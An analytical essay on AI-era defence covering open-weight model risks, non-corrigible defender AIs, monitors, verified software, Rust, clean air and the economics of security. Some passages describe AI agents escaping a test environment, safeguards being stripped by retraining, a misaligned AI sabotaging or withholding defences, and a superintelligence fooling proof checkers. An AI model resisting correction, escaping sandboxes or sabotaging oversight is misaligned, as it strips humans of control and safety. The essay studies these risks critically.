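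Attackers get the same benefits. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it. Many of the AI-assisted attacks that British officials saw in autumn 2026 used cheap open-weight models. Ng's example shows that an open model helped one defender, but not that such models help defenders more than attackers overall.

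Once an open-weight model can do a task, a commercial service that refuses it mainly inconveniences defenders, because a capable attacker can switch models. Commercial guardrails matter most for abilities that open models do not yet have. If closed models are only four months ahead, a two-week review uses up more than a tenth of that lead.

The argument for publishing a model is therefore weakest when the model is much more capable than existing open ones. Publishing it would help every defender the developer had turned away, but it would also permanently give attackers a new ability.

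### Defenders that act without human approval

Vetting determines who can direct a powerful AI, but those people still have to recognise a threat and give the right instructions. Byrnes considers a friendly but non-corrigible AGI, which would not depend on them because it would neither ask permission nor accept correction.

It would also avoid the hesitation he expects from people in charge of an obedient AGI. That hesitation could be fatal if the attacker could cause a catastrophe quickly. A supporter might add that a rogue AI could deceive or threaten operators into switching off an obedient defender, but not if nobody had the power to switch it off.

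Obedience has another danger. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which many groups have AGIs that follow human orders. The first group to attack would probably win, so a vicious person could order an attack while better people hoped for peace. A decisive act to stop AGI from spreading might prevent this, but according to the essay, such an act would probably be risky or bloody.

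The main objection to a defender that resists correction is that nobody could fix a mistake in its aims. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file, and its customers could delete it from their machines. An AI convinced it was right might treat both steps as attacks on its defences. Testing could make mistaken aims less likely, but the CrowdStrike file passed its automatic check, and human values are much harder to specify than the number of items a program should read.

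An alignment researcher interviewed by Rob Wiblin would train AI to have deference to human control as its only goal. Any other goal, even making the world good, could give the AI a reason to resist being shut down. But an AI with no values of its own would have no reason to refuse a vicious owner's orders.

The disagreement depends largely on how likely an obedient defender is to fail. Let c be the chance of catastrophe with a defender that people can correct, and n the chance with an uncorrectable defender whose aims are right. Let e be the chance that the uncorrectable defender's aims are wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. The uncorrectable defender is safer only if

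e < (c − n)/(1 − n)

| Chance of catastrophe with a correctable defender (c) | With an uncorrectable defender whose aims are right (n) | Highest acceptable chance of wrong aims (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 38% |
| 90% | 50% | 80% |

Someone who expects correctable defenders to work well should demand near certainty about the other system's aims, while someone who expects them to fail, as Byrnes does in many scenarios, might accept a large risk. But e is very hard to estimate, and the system's builders would probably be too optimistic about it.

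The comparison also leaves out a defender that acts without approval but still accepts correction. Patriot's automatic mode works this way. A defensive AI could cut off an intruder at once and let people reverse the decision later. This would avoid most of the delay of waiting for approval without making the AI's aims permanent. It would not help if the first action did irreparable harm, or if a rogue AI had already deceived the people in charge.

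Another alternative is to divide the work among many institutions. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that they could together bring about a decisive result without any of them carrying out a decisive act alone. It says this is safer than having one laboratory plan to do everything itself, partly because of how other laboratories and armed forces might react to such a plan. It concedes that the institutions would have to solve very difficult coordination problems.

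### Limiting powerful defenders without slowing them down

Several designs limit a defender's powers without requiring a person to approve every action. Narrowing the defender's scope gives the most protection if an attacker takes it over, because the attacker cannot use powers the defender lacks. Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping agents that can attack inside closely audited practice networks, and using the lessons from them to build agents that can only defend. The practice networks would need strong isolation, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

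By its own account, Reclaim Security, a company in Anthropic's programme, uses AI to inform its research, but the AI "never runs the fix". The company says changes to customers' systems follow fixed rules and are reversible. The design should limit the damage from a misled model, but it also prevents the AI from improvising when an attack does not fit the rules.

Expiry dates are more useful against theft. If a key lasts seven days and somebody steals it at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. OpenAI's agents went from finding Hugging Face credentials to administrator-level access in less than two days, so weekly expiry would probably not have stopped them. It would do more against an intruder who wanted to stay hidden for months. Emergency powers could expire after a few hours, but someone would have to be available to renew them if the attack continued.

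An independent monitor can catch mistakes that the defender misses. If a defender makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 actions and a monitor misses one mistake in ten, only one action in 10,000 leads to disaster, provided their errors are unrelated. If both rely on the same false assumption, the monitor may catch nothing. CrowdStrike's automatic check failed this way, because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 pieces of information. A simpler monitor that counted crashes on the first few machines could have stopped the update without examining its contents.

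Reversible actions help when a mistake gets past the monitor, but only if the way to reverse them still works. CrowdStrike could easily replace its file on a working machine, but not on one that crashed before it could connect. A safer design would let the machine restore the previous file automatically after two failed starts. An attacker might then cause failed starts to remove a new protection, so the machine should alert its owner whenever it restores an old file.

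## Defences built in advance and who pays for them

Monitors, expiry dates and reversible actions all limit a defender that acts during an attack. With a passive defence, such as a patch installed months earlier, nobody has to identify the attacker, approve a response or react within seconds. Owners also rarely need special legal authority, because they are changing their own software and buildings rather than entering somebody else's.

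Slow adoption and poor coordination still delay defences built in advance, but the delay comes before the attack, when losing a month is less likely to be fatal. Somebody also has to pay for these defences without knowing whether an attack will ever come.

### A helicopter that flew under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to protect vehicles from hackers by formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets its specification. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programme began with a red team, professional hackers hired to attack the vehicles. The team had six weeks with the documents and source code and found serious flaws in every vehicle. It took control of a small quadcopter in flight. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real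 World*, the team could also have crashed the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter with room for two pilots, or flown it anywhere.

Researchers spent the next 16 months rewriting much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that attacks that misused memory would not work, that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it would eventually act on every valid message. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

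Rewriting all the software on a real aircraft would take too long, so the researchers used seL4, an operating system kernel small enough to verify completely, to divide the mission computer into sealed compartments. Security-critical code ran in one, and ordinary, unverified camera software ran in another. They gave the red team full control of the camera compartment. In six weeks the team could not get out or disturb the flight. In one test it destroyed the camera software in mid-air, and the quadcopter flew on normally.

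In February 2017 the helicopter itself flew a mission over Arizona with a safety pilot aboard. Rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked it on the way. They compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

The proofs covered less than the whole helicopter:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| seL4's code does what its specification says | Proved |
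| One compartment cannot read or change another's data without permission | Proved, if engineers configure seL4 suitably |
| One compartment cannot learn secrets by timing another's activity | Not proved |
| The hardware works correctly | Assumed |
| The encryption is sound | Assumed |
| The helicopter as a whole is secure | Argued informally from the proofs and the design |

Radio jamming was outside the programme's scope. An attacker who knows what a proof assumes will look for weaknesses in those assumptions, which can work even against very good software. Researchers who stress-tested software compilers found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. The CompCert bugs were all in parts that the proof assumed were correct, and six years of processor time spent testing the part it covered found no errors.

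The people who managed HACMS and the people who built seL4 wrote these accounts, so both groups had an interest in success. But the tests were demanding, because the red team had the source code and began one test already inside the system. DARPA (2025) adds that the attacks exposed weaknesses the researchers could fix before deployment. The tests don't show how the helicopter would fare against an AI that could spend much longer than six weeks looking for weaknesses.

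Proving software correct can take far more work than writing it. seL4 took two person-years to write and 11 more to prove correct, with 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, verifying 5 million lines would take about 5,500 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods worldwide. Compartments reduce the labor because only a small part of the system needs a proof, and Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of adapting the helicopter.

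Compartments also help with old software. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported running existing, unmodified mission software for a group of drones inside a compartment on seL4. The drones flew a surveillance mission in a simulation that used the real computing hardware. The old software still has its flaws, but an intruder who exploits them should not be able to reach anything outside the compartment.

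### Removing one kind of flaw from Android

A cheaper approach is to use programming languages that make memory-safety flaws very hard to introduce. These common flaws let a program read or write memory it should not touch, such as the space beyond the end of a message. C and C++ largely leave it to programmers to avoid them, while memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. After Google began using Rust for new parts of Android, its phone operating system, the number of memory-safety flaws fell sharply.

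| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | |
| 2023 | About 70 | |
| 2024 | 36 (projected in September) | 24% |
| 2025 | | Under 20% |

The counts for 2019 and 2024 come from Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024), which also reports that the 2024 count was roughly half that of 2023. The 2022 count comes from the security company ThreatDown, and the latest share comes from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). Between 2019 and 2024, the count halved about every 1.9 years.

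Google did not have to rewrite all of its old code to achieve this. Google (2024) explains that most flaws are in new or recently changed code and that the number in any given body of code decays exponentially as people find and fix them. If flaws last λ years on average, the share left after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last three years on average, for instance, 19% of today's flaws would remain after five years and 4% after ten. A company that stops adding new flaws therefore gets most of the benefit fairly soon.

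This decay happened while people did most of the searching for flaws. Code that seemed safe because nobody had found a flaw in it for years may be less safe against AI models like the one in Project Glasswing.

The switch to Rust closed most of one route into Android, but it did little about other kinds of flaw, which attackers could still use. If the counts and percentages for 2019 and 2024 cover the same set of flaws, the number of these other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114.

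Rust seems extremely effective against memory-safety flaws, the kind it is designed to prevent. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, counts one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even five or six would mean only about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The true gap may be smaller, because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code.

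Google fixed that one flaw before public release. On many phones it would have been harmless anyway, because Android surrounds some blocks of memory with guard pages that turn this kind of error into a crash. The case is a good argument for having more than one layer of protection.

Rust also saved Google work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These are Google's figures about its own project, though many of the same programmers work in both languages. If the figures are right, adopting the safer language was in Google's own interest.

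Many other projects have not switched to memory-safe languages. More than half of critical open-source projects are written in languages without memory safety, according to a report by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, cited by Cybersecurity Dive. When a project does switch, that does not protect a hospital device that will never receive the new version.

### Clean air and protective equipment

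Some defences against disease work in a similar way, without anyone having to know what the pathogen is or who released it. Filters remove airborne particles whether they carry influenza or an engineered pathogen. Ventilation replaces contaminated air with fresh air, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate airborne germs. A respirator, a close-fitting mask, filters what its wearer breathes in. By contrast, scientists can't develop a vaccine until they have identified its target.

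The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, gives the risk of catching a disease in a shared room as

risk = 1 − e^(−D)

D is the dose a person breathes in, measured in units chosen so that the formula works. It is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air, so quadrupling that supply cuts D to a quarter. A respirator that blocks 90% of particles cuts it by another factor of ten.

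| Risk in ordinary air | With four times as much clean air | With clean air and a 90% respirator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 44% | 5.6% |

Clean air alone protects people less when they spend hours in a heavily contaminated room, because even a quarter of a very large dose may infect them. The model also assumes that air mixes evenly, so someone sitting face to face with an infected person would get less protection from a filter across the room than it predicts.

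An outbreak shrinks if precautions push its reproduction number, R₀, below 1. R₀ is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3 and a stronger immune system by 1.5. These factors multiply to 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20.

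He writes that this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists usually put R₀ for measles at 12 to 18, so a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread. His claim holds only near the top of his range. His factors are also rough guesses, and the factor of 3 depends on people going into quarantine when a sensor alerts them, so it is not a passive defence.

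Partial coverage weakens the effect considerably. Suppose a share f of transmission happens in buildings where clean air cuts it to a quarter. The reproduction number becomes

R₀ × (1 − f + f/4)

For a disease with an R₀ of 3, clean air that covers half of all transmission lowers the reproduction number only to about 1.9, so the epidemic keeps growing. Clean air would have to cover about 89% of transmission to stop the epidemic on its own. A programme for schools and offices might fall well short of that if people also infect one another at home.

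Protective equipment is most useful if people already have it. If infections double every three days and it takes 30 days to make and deliver respirators, there will be about 1,000 times as many infections by the time they arrive. A stockpile avoids that delay, and planners can work out its cost in advance. Suppose a country buys a $40 reusable respirator for each of 5 million essential workers and replaces them every ten years. That costs $200 million, or $20 million a year. If the stockpile would save $10 billion in a severe epidemic, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of one is above 0.2%.

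Respirators and air filters do not protect against a pathogen that spreads through water or insect bites, and respirators protect workers only when worn.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of much of the economy. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens and then triggers them, killing most people within hours.

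Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors. Sensors that read the genetic sequence of any virus in the air could reveal a slow-spreading pathogen long before its maker triggered it.

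He expects such an attack to harm people, but argues that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position to lose. He accepts that his biological arguments leave out tiny killer drones and "mirror life", artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

Buterin is similarly optimistic about software. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would have a great advantage at first. But once developers have one too, they can search every program before releasing it, and attackers will find only what the developers missed. He expects flaws to survive where it is hard to specify what people want, or where nobody cares enough about security, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

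He says all of this depends on three conditions. Local authorities outside the hostile AI's control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. To help people resist persuasion, he proposes giving them AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. If there is too little time to equip everybody, he would start with politicians, officials and others who make important decisions.

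Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that longer timelines would leave more room for it. He mainly disagrees about who would do the preparing. He expects power to be so concentrated by then that every superhuman AI may be misaligned, with no friendly rival to install the filters. People also can't be given loyal AI advisers if nobody knows how to make an AI loyal. He adds that France could keep its power grid safe from hackers and still lose to an army of robots.

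In a related objection in the comments, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that if the defences come from AI, a misaligned AI can fail to produce the ones that would stop it, or produce bad versions. Tom Davidson replied that this would be risky for the AI, because human experts could draw up their own list of the best defences and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant. An AI company today can neglect a useful reform without anyone taking it as proof of bad intentions.

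Kokotajlo also feared that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thought a six-month gap might not matter much, since fitting out the world's buildings takes years anyway. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might join forces against humans. Davidson answered that any of them could instead make a deal with humans and betray the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, had not yet read Buterin's post but objected to the general idea that defence will keep pace. He pointed out that when chatbots began to worsen some users' delusions, nobody had already built an AI to talk those users out of them. He also doubted that a first disaster would lead to heavy investment in defence, since governments did not even stop risky virus research after Covid-19.

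The risk of sabotage is a serious objection to waiting for superhuman AI to build the defences, but a much weaker objection to a filter or verified kernel that people finish before such an AI exists. Formal proofs might extend that protection a little further, because a small, trusted program can check a proof written by an untrusted AI. One commenter, Thane Ruthenis, expected a superintelligence to get around this check by exploiting bugs in the checker or misleading people about what the proof established. Experience with CompCert suggests that people can misunderstand what a proof established even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

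Persuasion is the hardest threat to prepare for. A patch cannot stop an AI from talking a building manager into switching off the filters. Passive defences that take time and several people to remove would make this harder, though an AI that could persuade one person might also persuade the others.

Defences built in advance are also weak against threats that nobody foresaw. Demski expected a superintelligence to find a better attack than any people can think of. Buterin nevertheless wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a hostile AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo shares this preference but notes that countries deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible.

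### Why useful defences go unbought

Even if a defence works, people might not buy it. *Economics*, a chapter from a security textbook, recounts that researchers began to realise around 2000 how many security failures came from bad incentives rather than technical errors.

The economist Hal Varian treats the reliability of a shared system as a public good. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which it can depend on the efforts of the people who use it. Two of them, weakest link and best shot, appeared earlier in a general theory of public goods by Hirshleifer (1983). If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n participants, the three cases are:

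| Case | Level of protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Patching machines to slow a worm that picks targets at random |
| Weakest link | The smallest x | Keeping out an intruder who needs only one unpatched machine |
| Best shot | The largest x | Writing a patch or a verified kernel that everyone can copy |

Suppose ten firms would each gain 10 from a security measure that costs 30, and one purchase would protect them all (a "best-shot" case). The total gain would be 100, so buying the measure would leave the group 70 better off. But a firm that bought it alone would lose 20, so no firm buys it.

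Sharing the cost helps, but every firm would still prefer the others to pay. If all ten contribute 3, each is 7 ahead. If one drops out, the other nine pay 3.33 each and are still 6.67 ahead, while the one that left gets the full 10 without paying. When enough firms reason this way, the scheme collapses. An agreement that takes effect only if all ten sign would remove the reason to drop out, because a firm that stayed out would get nothing. But it would also let a single stubborn firm block the purchase.

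The problem disappears if one participant is big enough. A firm that gained 40 would buy the measure on its own and protect the other nine for free. Google is in roughly this position with Android, and the time its programmers save makes the decision even easier.

When protection depends on everyone's total effort, the same shortage develops more gradually. If every 3 that a firm spends is worth 1 to each of the ten firms, the spending creates 10 in value, but the firm that pays gets back only 1. Clean indoor air works the same way, because a building's owner pays for the filters while much of the benefit goes to people whom visitors would otherwise have infected later.

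In the weakest-link case, the difficulty is instead that firms may not trust each other to pay. Suppose each firm has to spend 3 on its own network, and each gains 10 only if all of them do it. A firm that expects the others to pay will pay too, since it ends up 7 ahead, but if one firm doubts the others and keeps its money, everyone is left unprotected.

Now suppose one of the ten is a hospital with old equipment, which would have to spend 12 to gain 10. It won't, so all ten go without a defence that would cost 39 in total and be worth 100. If the other nine gave the hospital 3, or about 0.33 each, all ten would gain more than they spent. Helping the participant that finds protection hardest can therefore be the cheapest defence for the others, though in practice they may not know which one it is.

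### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free encryption library that many websites and companies rely on. Before 2014, a small group of developers maintained it with little money from the businesses that used it. Each business could reasonably assume that somebody else was checking the code, and any business that paid for a check would have shared the benefit with all the others. OpenSSL was a nearly pure best-shot case, since one careful review would have protected every user.

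In 2014 researchers at Codenomicon and Google independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. Fisher and colleagues explain that OpenSSL failed to check the length of the data it handled, which allowed attackers to extract secret keys and other sensitive information from affected computers. An attack left no trace, so users could not tell whether they had been attacked.

Heartbleed was a memory-safety flaw of the kind that Rust is designed to prevent. Researchers have since verified two functions of the sort OpenSSL provides, with 407 lines of code and 14,400 lines of proof, and the verified code ran as fast as OpenSSL's. But Heartbleed came from a missing check outside the mathematics of the encryption, so a sponsor who paid to verify only the mathematics would have left the flaw in place.

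The flaw also shows why the ten-firm example makes the decision look too easy. Before 2014 nobody knew that this check was missing or how much it would cost the users. A business asked to contribute would have been paying for a review that might find nothing.

### Subsidy, liability and mandates

Governments can pay for the defence themselves, make companies liable for the harm that insecure products cause, or require protection by law. These remedies give quite different results when applied to the ten firms.

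| Remedy | Result for ten firms that could share one measure |
|---|---|
| Government buys the measure | 30 spent, 100 gained |
| Law requires each firm to contribute 3 | 30 spent, 100 gained |
| Law requires each firm to buy its own | 300 spent, 100 gained |
| Liability raises each firm's gain from 10 to 35 | Any firm would now pay alone, but each still hopes another will |

Subsidy suits best-shot defences such as seL4 or a review of OpenSSL, because one payment can protect every user without the government having to supervise each one. DARPA paid for HACMS and was still funding related work in 2025 through a successor programme, PROVERS. Choosing what to fund and continuing to fund it is difficult. A library needs maintenance for as long as people use it, and paying to find more flaws, as in Project Glasswing, helps less if nobody pays maintainers to fix them.

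Liability gives companies a reason to look for weaknesses that no official has thought of. Fisher and colleagues note that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. They think verification might become a very good investment in some industries if companies had to pay for the damage. Liability would be hard to apply to a flaw like Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, because victims can hardly sue over an attack if they cannot tell whether it took place. Suing OpenSSL's developers would also have been counterproductive, because people would probably stop giving software away. It makes more sense to hold liable the companies that sell products containing the free code, because they can pay for a review and spread the cost over their customers.

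The car industry offers some evidence that companies respond to a security flaw when they bear the consequences themselves. In 2010 and 2011 researchers showed that they could take control of a car's software, eventually without touching the car, but they did not name the manufacturer. In 2015 two other researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter was driving it on a highway. Fisher and colleagues observe that this revealed no fundamentally new security problem, yet it led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Publicity, safety regulation and fear of lawsuits may all have contributed, so the recall does not show how much liability alone mattered.

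Mandates suit weakest-link defences, where each participant has to protect its own part and one careless participant can undo everyone else's work. They can also make firms more confident that others will do their share. But the hospital in the earlier example would still have to pay 12, so a mandate works better there with a subsidy. A mandate can create new weaknesses too. Since 1996, American law has required cars to have a standard diagnostic port under the steering wheel, and the 2010 researchers used that port to replace the software throughout the car.

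Fisher and colleagues expect full proofs of correctness to remain too expensive for some industries, such as online entertainment, unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them. For other industries, they hope governments will use their power as customers. If military contracts required proofs, companies would have to learn to produce them, and could then use the same skills to make safer insulin pumps and pacemakers.
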